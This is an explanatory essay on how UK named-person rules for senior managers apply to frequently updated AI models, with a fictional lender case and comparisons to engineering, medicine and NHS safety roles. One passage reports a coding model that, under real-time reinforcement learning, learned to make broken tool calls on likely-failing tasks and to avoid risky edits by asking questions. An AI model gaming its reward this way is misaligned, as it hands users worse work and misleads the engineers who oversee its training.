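# Naming a responsible person for AI models that keep changing

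## How models keep changing, and what it means to name a responsible person

In some industries, a company must name the individual who answers for a part of its business, a product or a safety decision. If something goes wrong, that person has to explain it and may lose money, a job or a licence. We call such rules a named-person regime. They suit things that stay the same long enough for the named person to examine them. AI models increasingly don't, because companies keep retraining, patching and replacing them. Many people work on each change, and AI now does part of that work too.

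UK rules require senior managers in finance to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach, meaning what a competent person in their role would have done. On 28 January 2026, Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, spoke to companies that test AI products with the regulator. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) asked "what does 'reasonable steps' look like when the model you rely on updates weekly". He also asked about models with parts outside the firm's direct control and models whose behaviour shifts when new data comes in.

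The FCA wrote its rules for firms with systems that changed occasionally, predictable models and clear internal responsibility. Mills argued that AI challenges all of that. His full review appeared in July 2026, and CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's summary of it, still treats the application of "reasonable steps" as an open question. In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) added examples of good practice and of areas for improvement. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece for a trade magazine, found that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

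### How a deployed model changes

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training on data. A product built on a model also contains written instructions, tools, filters and settings, and changing any of these can alter what users get, just as changing the weights can. An *update* is any change that can alter a model's behaviour in use. Many updates never become part of a *release*, which is one or more updates that a company puts into use at a definite time under an identifiable version.

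Retraining is the most orderly kind of change. The developer fits the weights again, usually on newer data. A modelling team decides when, often with a risk committee's approval, and the result normally gets a new version number. Retraining can still be hard to follow. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, describes a pricing model that retrains every month, draws partly on outside companies' data and produces outputs that the pricing team cannot fully trace. The big AI companies release new models almost as often. Google's developer log lists four general releases in its Flash line, versions 3.5 to 3.8, between 19 May and 2 September 2026, the last two about three weeks apart.

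Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards, and the company that does it often didn't make the original. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The company that fine-tunes a model decides when to do it and usually numbers the result, but nobody can tell from that number how someone else trained the base model.

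Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, by pushing the model towards outputs that earn a higher score, called the reward. Developers do much of this before a model goes on sale, but Cursor continues after release, using its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' exchanges with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its test suites and, if nothing important has got worse, deploys the new copy behind the product's "Auto" setting. The cycle takes about five hours, so running it continuously would produce more than thirty versions a week. A company that froze its models would give up modest but real improvements. In one comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by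 3.13%, and the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often.

In such a loop the engineers choose the reward and the pass mark for the tests, but nobody chooses the particular behaviour that results, and some of it is unwelcome. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model was therefore never penalised for broken calls, and it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Staff noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each such episode serves as a bug report. That is fair, though staff learn of these problems only after customers have used the model.

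Other updates don't change the weights. A system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation, and a product team can rewrite it in an afternoon. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, to keep replies short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no sign of harm from the instruction. While investigating complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and scores fell by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

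Two earlier changes had made the investigation harder. In March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Claude Code's version number changed during these weeks, but the affected models kept the same names through all three changes.

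Much the same is true of settings and filters. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company lowered the thinking time of one GPT-5.2 mode by mistake on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. ChatGPT also has a router that picks which model will answer when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. Product, safety or operations staff usually make such changes, which may be recorded only as a line in a log.

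A company that rents a model also gets its supplier's updates. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after 3.7 came out. In March OpenAI fixed how GPT-5.4 reads images without renaming the model, and noted in its *Changelog* that customers did not need to do anything. OpenAI also offers a model name, chat-latest, that always points to the everyday model ChatGPT currently uses. It released chat-latest on 5 May and had changed the model behind that name three times by 6 August.

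Customers can avoid much of this by asking for a snapshot, a fixed version whose behaviour should stay consistent. OpenAI's *chat-latest* page describes this option and recommends a different model for most work. But a fixed version lasts only until the supplier retires it, as Google's October notice shows. The supplier decides when that happens and controls the version number, if there is one. All these changes were listed in public logs, so when a customer misses an update, it is often because nobody on their side read about it.

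Finally, behaviour can change without anyone starting the change. Some products store details from past conversations and use them in later ones, so two people using the same version get different answers. A company decides once to switch this memory on, and the changes that follow involve no further decision or new version number. A model can also become less accurate because the people or markets it deals with have changed. This is one form of drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour or accuracy that updates can also cause. TLT, another law firm, reports that Mills's review identified drift and the opacity of more autonomous systems as a possible weak point in accountability. Models that help to train themselves or their successors make the problem harder still.

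### Work, accountability, liability and blame

"Who is responsible for this update?" can mean four different things. It can mean who did the work, such as the people who wrote, tested and shipped Anthropic's line about short replies. It can mean who is accountable, so who has to explain what happened and can face a sanction. This may be a manager who never saw the line. It can mean who is legally liable, so who a court or regulator can punish or order to pay. This is often the company, and in some fields it is liable even when nobody was careless. Or it can mean who is morally to blame, which depends on what people knew, could have found out and were free to do.

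Any one of the four can easily exist without the others. By Anthropic's account, the people who shipped the line had seen weeks of clean results, so it is hard to blame anyone much. A customer might still reasonably want one person at the company to explain why the product got worse. An engineer who hides a bad test result is to blame even if no rule names that engineer. A named-person regime establishes in advance who is accountable, and it may add personal liability. It cannot establish who is to blame, and much of the unease about such regimes comes from the suspicion that they punish people who did nothing wrong.

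### What a regime has to fix

Every regime that names a responsible person has to specify what that person is responsible for, what standard of conduct they must meet, and what penalty they face if they don't meet it. For example, the UK's senior managers rules make named individuals responsible for regulated activities and require them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Violating these rules can lead to fines and bans.

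The named person can be responsible for a business area, a product or a single decision. If the rules leave this vague, several managers can each blame another after a failure. The standard might require the person to take reasonable steps, to show the care their profession expects, or to succeed, however careful they were. Without a standard, the person cannot tell beforehand what to do, and whoever judges the matter afterwards has only hindsight to go on. Sanctions can range from lost pay to prosecution, but without any, naming a person is only a formality.

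These choices constrain one another. A person who answers for a whole division cannot check every detail, so a wide remit usually comes with a lenient standard. A strict standard with a heavy sanction is fair only if the person has the power to prevent what they would be punished for. Without that power, sensible people may also refuse the job.

### A month at a lender

Alder Loans is a fictional lender whose head of lending, Helen Marsh, is the named person for consumer credit. Alder rents a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and written explanations, summarises them and scores how steady the income looks. Alder's own scoring model combines that score with credit-bureau data to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Alder lends if the chance is below 6% and refuses if it is above 9%. Between 6% and 9%, a human underwriter reads the summary and decides.

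| Date | What changes | Who decides | Trace at Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Alder retrains its scoring model on recent repayments | A committee that Marsh chairs | Version 4.3, with a test report |
| 4 June | The supplier puts a newer language model behind the name Alder uses | The supplier | None; the notice is in the supplier's public log |
| 11 June | A new line in the prompt asks for shorter summaries, to save money | A product manager | An entry in the code history |
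| 17 June | The upper limit for human review falls from 9% to 8%, to clear a backlog | The head of operations | A changed setting |
| All month | A large local employer moves its staff to irregular shifts | Nobody at Alder | None |

By the end of June, Alder's records still show version 4.3, but approvals among applicants with irregular incomes have fallen from 60% to 45%. Several changes that each looked harmless alone caused the drop. The newer language model scores irregular income lower, more borderline applicants are refused automatically, and the underwriters who review the rest no longer see the applicant's explanation because the short summary leaves it out. The employer's new shifts have also put more people in the affected group.

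Marsh's responsibility depends on the wording of her job description. If it covers "consumer credit decisions", she answers for all of that month's decisions. If it covers "approved models", she answers only for version 4.3, which works just as it did in its tests.

The standard Marsh had to meet is no clearer. She could have had someone read the supplier's log, or asked for a fixed version while one was available. She could have ordered a full retest after the prompt changed, though Anthropic tested one such change for weeks and missed the damage. A weekly check of approvals by type of applicant would probably have been most useful, since it can catch a problem whatever the cause. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review also prefers continuous monitoring to validation at a single point in time. But nobody had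 told Marsh that monitoring would count for more than her committee and its test report.

A regulator who wanted to fine Marsh would need to show when the breach began and what she had failed to do by then. The one change she approved was sound. The product manager and the head of operations hold no named role, so only Alder can discipline them, and the supplier is outside the regime. A fine for weak monitoring would be the easiest to defend, but its size would have little to do with how much harm the applicants suffered.

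### Where people disagree

There are five main views on who should answer for a model like Alder's:

- Existing senior managers already answer for every update, because they answer for the business that uses the model.
- A qualified person should sign each release before it goes into use, much as an engineer signs a design.
- A person should answer for the change process: which updates staff may make, how they test them and what makes them stop.
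- The company should answer, and no single person.
- AI developers should have named officers of their own, since many of the changes start with them.

The disagreement is about three questions. Can anyone trace a harm to one person when many people and training runs produced the model? Can any individual know and control enough to answer for it, especially if the model helps to change itself? Does naming a person make anyone more careful?

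## The view that existing senior managers already answer for every update

In the UK regulators' view, Alder Loans already has someone who answers for everything that happened in June. Helen Marsh runs consumer lending, so she answers for what it does, whichever model is running that day. She is responsible for a part of the business, and an update only changes a tool inside that part. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, says, "The accountability travels with the function, not with the technology." On this view, no retraining, prompt edit or switch by a supplier can transfer or end her responsibility.

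David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, defended this position before MPs in October 2025. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the chair asked how a regulator would notice a glitch in a model that learns from itself. Geale replied that firms were moving cautiously because "somebody is on the hook" under the senior managers rules. The chair took this to mean the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale said the person responsible could also be a business unit head, depending on where the firm used the technology.

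He did not expect his supervisors to examine individual models, and he admitted that they would not spot a rogue piece of data. They ask what a firm designed a product to do, what customers actually got and what controls the firm has. If the results look wrong, the firm should correct them and then find the cause. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, compared this with the supervision of trading, where supervisors cannot check every position in a bank's trading book, so they check the framework around it.

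The trading comparison is the best argument for this view. A bank's positions change thousands of times a day and the head of trading sees almost none of the changes, yet few people conclude that he or she can't answer for the desk. The head of trading sets limits, hires competent people, watches the losses and halts trading when someone breaks a limit. Marsh could do much the same. She doesn't need to know why the new language model scores irregular incomes lower, as long as she has arranged for someone to notice that it does.

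But a trading desk's profit or loss can be measured in pounds every evening, while lending to people with irregular incomes has no equally convenient measure. An applicant whom Alder wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the mistake doesn't show up in the repayment figures. Marsh has to decide which outcomes to count before she can watch them, and the trading comparison doesn't help her choose.

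### From approval to sanction

This view is based on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

Before someone takes up a senior management role, the firm must satisfy itself that the person is fit for it, and a regulator must approve the appointment. The application includes a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what the person will answer for. Banks, larger insurers and the largest other firms must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity and business area, and keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together.

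The regulators' argument relies heavily on this last rule. If every area has an owner, every model in use has one too, including models that didn't exist when the firm drew up the map. Smaller firms don't have to divide up the whole business in this way, so a head of lending there may hold no approved role. Responsibility then tends to fall to the directors or the chief executive, who work less closely with the model.

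A senior manager must follow a set of conduct rules. The manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. He or she may delegate, but only to a suitable person, and must then oversee that person's work. The manager must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to hear. Marsh can therefore leave the testing of models to a specialist, but she must still oversee it.

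If the firm breaks a rule, the *duty of responsibility* allows a regulator to sanction the manager personally. The regulator has to prove three things:

- The firm committed a breach.
- The manager was responsible, at the time, for the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

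Parliament originally passed a law that would have required bank managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the requirement in 2016. Regulators can also act on a manager's breach of the conduct rules without proving a breach by the firm, but they must then show that the manager was personally at fault, either by acting deliberately or by falling below a reasonable standard.

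In Marsh's case, the first of the three points could be the hardest for the FCA to prove, because a fall in approvals is not in itself a breach. The FCA would have to show, for example, that Alder had violated the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. So "answering for every update" may mean only that Marsh is the right person to explain all five of June's changes, not that a regulator could fairly punish Marsh for them.

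The certification part of the regime covers people below the senior managers. Each year, firms must themselves certify that staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. In firms that trade by algorithm, one of these jobs includes approving the use of a trading algorithm or a material change to one. Regulators did not think naming the head of the business was enough for trading algorithms, but they have created no equivalent job for people who approve changes to lending models.

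The Treasury and both regulators have been trying to make the regime cheaper to run. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from statute so that regulators could replace them with something lighter, and the FCA proposed giving firms longer to report changes to statements of responsibilities. These proposals would change paperwork and approvals but keep the core of the regime, in which a named manager is judged on whether they took reasonable steps.

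### Why no senior manager is responsible for AI as such

An alternative is to create a new approved role, a senior manager for AI. The regulators asked about this in a 2022 discussion paper and reported in October 2023 that most respondents didn't think a new AI responsibility would help. Firms use AI in lending, fraud detection, customer service and many other areas, so a head of AI would have to answer for lending decisions, for example, without running the lending business. The head of lending would then have an excuse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and the PRA held to this position when they gave evidence to MPs.

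The firm's lawyers expect that in practice attention will often fall on the chief operations function, the approved role that normally covers technology. Geale gave MPs a slightly different answer, mentioning the head of the business unit. Both could be right, which leaves responsibility unclear. If Alder were a bank, the supplier's switch of 4 June would be both a technology change, which points to the head of operations, and a change in how Alder decides on loans, which points to Marsh. As Addleshaw Goddard also note, the rules prescribe no senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide for itself who is responsible. It could do so with a sentence or two in each manager's statement of responsibilities. Until it does, two managers could each regard a model as the other's, even though the rules require every area to have an owner.

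Banks have a third candidate under SS1/23, the PRA's 2023 principles for managing model risk, which is the risk of loss or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank must choose a senior manager to take overall responsibility for its model risk framework. This manager must make sure that the bank keeps an inventory of its models, ranks them by importance and complexity, has people independent of the developers test them, and fixes the weaknesses it finds. The people who build, own and use each model keep their own responsibilities.

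SS1/23 deals with changes mainly through validation. The bank validates a model before using it and again when it changes materially, and monitors its performance in between. A bank that buys a model must still satisfy itself that the model suits its intended use. This works well for something like Alder's version 4.3, which had a committee and a test report, but less well for the shorter summaries, because a product manager who edits one line of a prompt may not think of it as changing a model. A series of changes can also be material together even though none is material alone, as happened at Alder.

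Addleshaw Goddard point out that SS1/23 predates the widespread use of generative AI and doesn't explicitly address all of its risks. Mills found in his July review that continuous updates and outside suppliers strain these frameworks, which is one reason he prefers live monitoring. He also notes that many smaller firms manage models through general risk and compliance frameworks instead.

### What "reasonable steps" meant at TSB

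A case from before the current wave of AI is the best guide to how a regulator might treat a bad update. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company in TSB's corporate group, built and ran the platform with the help of many subcontractors. The data arrived safely, but problems with the platform made it hard for customers to use their accounts online, by phone and in branches. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

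In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. During the project, TSB had not formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. Shortly before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. It based this partly on statements from its subcontractors, some of whom had described work they still expected to finish. The PRA thought Abarca should have made sure TSB had better assurance before it went ahead.

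The PRA objected that Abarca had done too little to check whether the supplier's assurances were true. Nobody accused him of writing bad code or expected him to find the faults himself. The case supports the regulators' view, because the PRA could still say what a competent manager would have done, even though a supplier caused much of the trouble and no one person could have understood the technology.

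The case also suggests that Marsh should check her own supplier's updates. A claim in a release note that a new model is better, or that customers need not do anything, is the same kind of assurance as SABIS's letter. A careful lender would run the new model on some of its past applications and compare the scores, including those of people with irregular incomes.

The case is harder to extend to frequent updates. TSB's move had a date, a long period of preparation and a board that could have postponed it, so Abarca had an occasion to ask his questions. Alder's supplier changed the model one Thursday without asking anyone at Alder, and may do so again the next month. It would be absurd to require the assurance TSB needed in 2018 for every such change, but requiring none would make the duty meaningless. The Abarca case doesn't establish how much assurance between those extremes is enough, and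 because he settled, no tribunal had to decide.

### Five roles for the human

Mills instead asked what people still do when a firm uses AI, and his scale has five levels. His review provides the examples below and the findings on how well the senior managers rules work at each level.

| Level | The human's role | Example | How the rules hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's file | They operate effectively |
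| 2 | Collaborator: works together with AI | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case | They operate effectively |
| 3 | Consultant: decides after AI recommends | AI recommends business loans and underwriters guide the difficult cases | They operate effectively, but people may need to challenge the AI |
| 4 | Approver: authorises what AI has prepared | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity and an analyst approves it | Oversight gets harder |
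| 5 | Observer: monitors while AI acts within limits | AI adapts how it looks for crime and staff watch for drift | Firms will struggle to show meaningful human control |

Mills thinks accountability stays clear even at level 5, but becomes "harder to exercise". He also warns that without guidance a gap could open at that level, in which a regulator can't identify who was in fact responsible, or the responsible person can't exercise meaningful control. These claims are consistent if we distinguish being formally named as responsible from having control. The statement of responsibilities still names Marsh at level 5, but it is uncertain whether she or anyone else could have done much about a particular decision.

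Drift matters more as people move up the scale. A manager sets limits based on how a system behaves at the time, but its behaviour can then change while the limits and the approval stay the same. An operator who reads each summary may notice them getting worse. An observer doesn't look at individual results, so only good monitoring will reveal the change. Mills similarly argues that models that keep learning after deployment are harder to test and audit, so firms should watch them more closely and keep reliable records of their behaviour.

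Mills's finding that the rules work at the first three levels seems too optimistic, because his scale measures how much people delegate to AI, not how often the AI changes. He notes that adding AI to an automated loan assessment hardly alters the human's role. A lender could therefore replace its model every week and stay at the same level. Alder's underwriters were at level 3, deciding borderline cases after reading a summary, when the new prompt removed the applicant's explanation from it. They still made the decisions, but didn't know they had less information. The review does warn elsewhere that oversight weakens when reviewers lack the right information, but this can happen well before level 4.

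Mills is moderately hopeful about the higher levels, because future models may be less opaque and better tools for checking models before and after deployment could help managers to take reasonable steps. He also sees personal accountability as a check on firms that pursue growth above all else and treat fines as a business expense, though this depends on whether naming people changes what they do. His third recommendation is that the FCA track how much firms delegate to AI, clarify what it expects of senior managers and expect firms to have controls that detect when a system leaves its intended bounds. He thinks some rules will have to change if systems move beyond level 4. The recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) presents them as proposals for the regulator's board to consider.

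The Mills Review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the accountability model. That is some evidence in the model's favour, because these firms have to work under it. But firms that have already paid for one accountability system have good reason not to ask for another, and their satisfaction doesn't show that the system would work after a serious AI failure. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, lawyers at Slaughter and May describe the review as pushing the reliance on existing rules "to its limit".

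### Do managers know what is expected?

Many people who accept that senior managers should answer for AI still complain that nobody has told them how much care is enough. The Treasury Committee raised this complaint in its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The MPs accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, they asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance senior managers should have about their firms' AI. Eight days later, on the day of Mills's speech about weekly updates, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts were making a similar request.

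Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the authorities' replies came out on 16 April. The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. They said that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). The FCA promised examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules.

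There is a good case for this restraint. Geale had told the Committee that in a fast-moving field, overly prescriptive rules cause a regulator to miss things. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that under rules based on outcomes, firms know that a new technology does not change what regulators expect of them. A rule written in 2024 about retraining, for instance, might not have covered a supplier that silently redirects requests to a newer model, while a duty to watch what happens to customers covers both retraining and redirection.

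The examples the FCA published on 19 October came from its supervision, discussions with industry and firms that test AI with the regulator. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes them as an aid to applying the existing framework. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The warning is consistent with the TSB decision and rules out the defence that Marsh simply trusted her supplier, but it doesn't settle how much checking would have been enough. Rundle, as we saw, thought the examples as a whole did little to clarify the regulator's expectations.

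On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), about systems that take actions as well as give answers. It sets expectations for financial firms and for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer such products in finance. Including the providers makes sense, since they start many of the updates. But a technology company that doesn't carry on regulated financial business has no approved senior managers, so the FCA has no named person there to hold to its expectations. The manager at the financial firm still bears the burden of an unannounced update.

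Some firms argue that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand them. Mutton told MPs that in a joint survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they were using.

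How worrying this is depends on what a manager needs to understand. Hardly anyone fully understands a large language model, including the people who train it, so requiring full understanding would disqualify almost everyone. But a manager can understand what the model is for, how it tends to fail, who can change it and how the firm would find out that it had got worse. The FCA's position is reasonable if this is the understanding it requires.

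The regulators are persuasive on who should answer and on why detailed AI rules would age badly, but the lawyers' complaint still stands. Marsh still doesn't know whether to check her approval rates daily or monthly, or whether she may leave a supplier's updates untested if her monitoring is good. The FCA could answer these questions with a few worked examples, without writing any particular technology into its rules. After the Mills Review, lawyers at A&O Shearman wrote in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that they expected the senior managers rules to stay as they were, with some clarification for autonomous AI. Until that clarification comes, a cautious manager will probably do too much of what is easy to document, such as committee approvals, and perhaps too little of what would catch a bad update.

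### Other countries' versions

Other financial centres also name senior people as responsible for parts of a business, but the legal force of these arrangements varies. Under guidelines in effect since September 2021, Singapore's central bank expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions. The guidelines aren't law, but the central bank can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm.

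Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required brokers and fund managers to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions. These include information technology and each key line of business, so the two people who might answer for a model update are both on record. In guidance added in November 2024, the regulator made senior management responsible for overseeing the use of generative language models and told firms to manage the risks from outside providers.

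Ireland's system, in force for senior executives since July 2024, is the closest to Britain's. It has approved roles, statements of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps. The Irish central bank can also pursue individuals for breaking conduct standards without first linking them to a breach by their firm. That could matter if a manager ignored warnings about a model but the firm's breach was hard to prove.

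Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms register their accountable executives with the regulators. These executives must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious breaches, and they can lose deferred pay or be disqualified if they don't. Executives who hold the same responsibility are jointly accountable for it. If Alder were an Australian bank and had made both Marsh and its head of operations responsible for lending models, neither could avoid accountability by blaming the other, and each would have to worry about changes the other had made.

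## The view that a qualified person should sign each release

Helen Marsh answers for Alder's lending, but her role doesn't require her to examine a particular change on a particular day. Supporters of signatures see this as the weakness of a general remit. They want a qualified person to examine each release before the company uses it, and to sign it only if it is good enough. Each signature covers one version and one date, so if something later goes wrong, people need only ask whether the signer had good grounds for signing, not what they were responsible for or when they should have acted.

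Having a qualified person sign each release works only if the release stays unchanged after signing and the signer is competent to judge it and free to refuse. If staff can alter the release afterwards, the signature soon applies to a version that no longer exists. A signer who can't judge the release adds no check on it, and one who can't refuse serves only to take the blame for a release they couldn't stop.

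Requiring a signature might well have helped Alder in June, when a product manager shortened the summaries and the head of operations lowered the limit for human review, apparently without an outside check on either change. A signer would have had to ask what the underwriters would no longer see. Signing also creates an occasion to ask questions, as the date of TSB's move did for Abarca. The supplier's switch on 4 June is a harder case for this view, since using a fixed version would only have postponed the switch.

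The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, holds a similar view. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argued that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the licensing standards of professional engineers. It also wants upgrades to get the same standard of care as the first launch. An upgrade could still take less work than the launch, but no upgrade could be treated as too small to examine.

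### Engineers in responsible charge

State boards license engineers in the United States, and their national council, NCEES, writes model rules for them to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer signs, dates and seals final drawings, specifications, reports and calculations before a client or public agency receives them. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or was in *responsible charge* of it, meaning that he or she directly controlled and personally supervised it. For this to count, all of the following must be true and on record:

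- The client made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation and contributed before the work was complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final documents.
- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not enough to be in responsible charge. This standard is far stricter than what most companies would mean by signing off a model. Someone who receives a finished model and a test report on Thursday and approves them on Friday would not meet it. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a summary of North Carolina's rules, adds that the engineer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. Nobody at Cursor could have explained a decision to make broken tool calls, because the model learned to make them from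 its rewards and no person had decided that it should.

Engineers must refuse to seal work that falls short of accepted standards, fails to protect the public, or lies outside the fields they know. If someone overrules them and endangers the public, they must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer under pressure to sign can therefore point out that signing would break the rules, though they could still lose their job.

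When a document changes, someone must describe and date the revision. If a different engineer made the revision, that engineer must also sign and seal it. An engineer who takes over unfinished work must redo the professional part, including the calculations, rather than just countersign it. A digital signature must become invalid if any data in the file changes.

AI companies could easily copy this last rule. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, prompt, tools and settings, and the hash changes if any of them does. If Alder's product had run only with a signature matching the current hash, nobody could have put the new prompt into use without a new signature. But Alder can't compute a hash of weights that only its supplier holds, and a product that remembers past conversations would need a new signature after nearly every conversation.

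Engineering boards have considered AI, but as a tool that engineers use. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes on a statement that NCEES adopted in 2025. Under the statement, which isn't law in Idaho, engineers remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and must check its outputs independently. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board likewise expects engineers to keep responsible charge of all the work.

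### The Qualified Person and the medicine batch

Every medicine manufacturer in the EU must name at least one Qualified Person. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), this person certifies each batch in a register, which the company must keep for at least five years. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives the wording of the certificate, which confirms that the company made the batch in line with good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation (the official permission to sell it).

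The Qualified Person confirms only that each batch of a medicine matches what regulators approved, not that the medicine is a good one. The company that holds the authorisation remains responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and effectiveness throughout its life. AI models rarely have anything like an approved specification to match, so a person signing a model would have to judge whether it was good enough as well as whether staff had followed the process.

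The Qualified Person relies mostly on evidence from other people. They must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register has an entry. Annex 16 lists 21 further matters that they may delegate, such as audits of suppliers, test results and investigations into anything unusual. For these, they can rely on the company's quality system, but must keep checking that it is reliable. This is closer to Marsh's duty to oversee her specialists than to an engineer's responsible charge.

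The Qualified Person is unusually well placed to refuse to certify a batch. An uncertified batch must stay in quarantine, so the company can't sell it by ignoring the objection. If the usual person is away, only another named Qualified Person who knows the product can take over. The UK's *Code of Practice for Qualified Persons* (2009) obliges Qualified Persons to decline work on types of product they don't know well enough, and lets them ask their professional body for confidential advice if they face undue pressure. Certifying a batch without adequate checks can count as misconduct, and a professional body can remove the person from its register. The European Parliament and Council allow member states to suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

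If the manufacturing process changes, the company must evaluate the effect and finish any extra checks before certification. The Qualified Person may still certify a batch that had an unexpected deviation if the product meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment shows that the effect is negligible, but the company must correct the cause.

The EU is replacing the directive. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the new rules in November. The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

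### Clinical Safety Officers and military duty holders

Health software in England has an arrangement that fits updates better. DCB0129, the NHS standard for companies that make such software, requires each company to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. In the 2018 version, the officer must be a registered clinician who knows about risk management. The company keeps a *hazard log* of the ways its software could harm patients and what it has done about each one. It then argues in a *safety case* that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the officer approves this document. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or other organisation that uses the software to do the same, with its own officer.

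The company must put later modifications through the same process and revise the safety case where needed. The officer can use the hazard log to check which hazards an update affects, without starting from nothing. A log at Alder might have included "underwriter lacks the applicant's explanation", and anyone comparing the new prompt with that entry would have seen the problem. The officer has less power to refuse than a Qualified Person, because the standard has no equivalent of the quarantine for uncertified medicine. Much of the protection comes from the officer being a registered clinician, who answers to a professional regulator as well as an employer.

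British military aviation made individuals personally responsible for safety after a safety case failed. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. BAE Systems had written the safety case, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports, so its signature was little evidence that the aircraft was safe.

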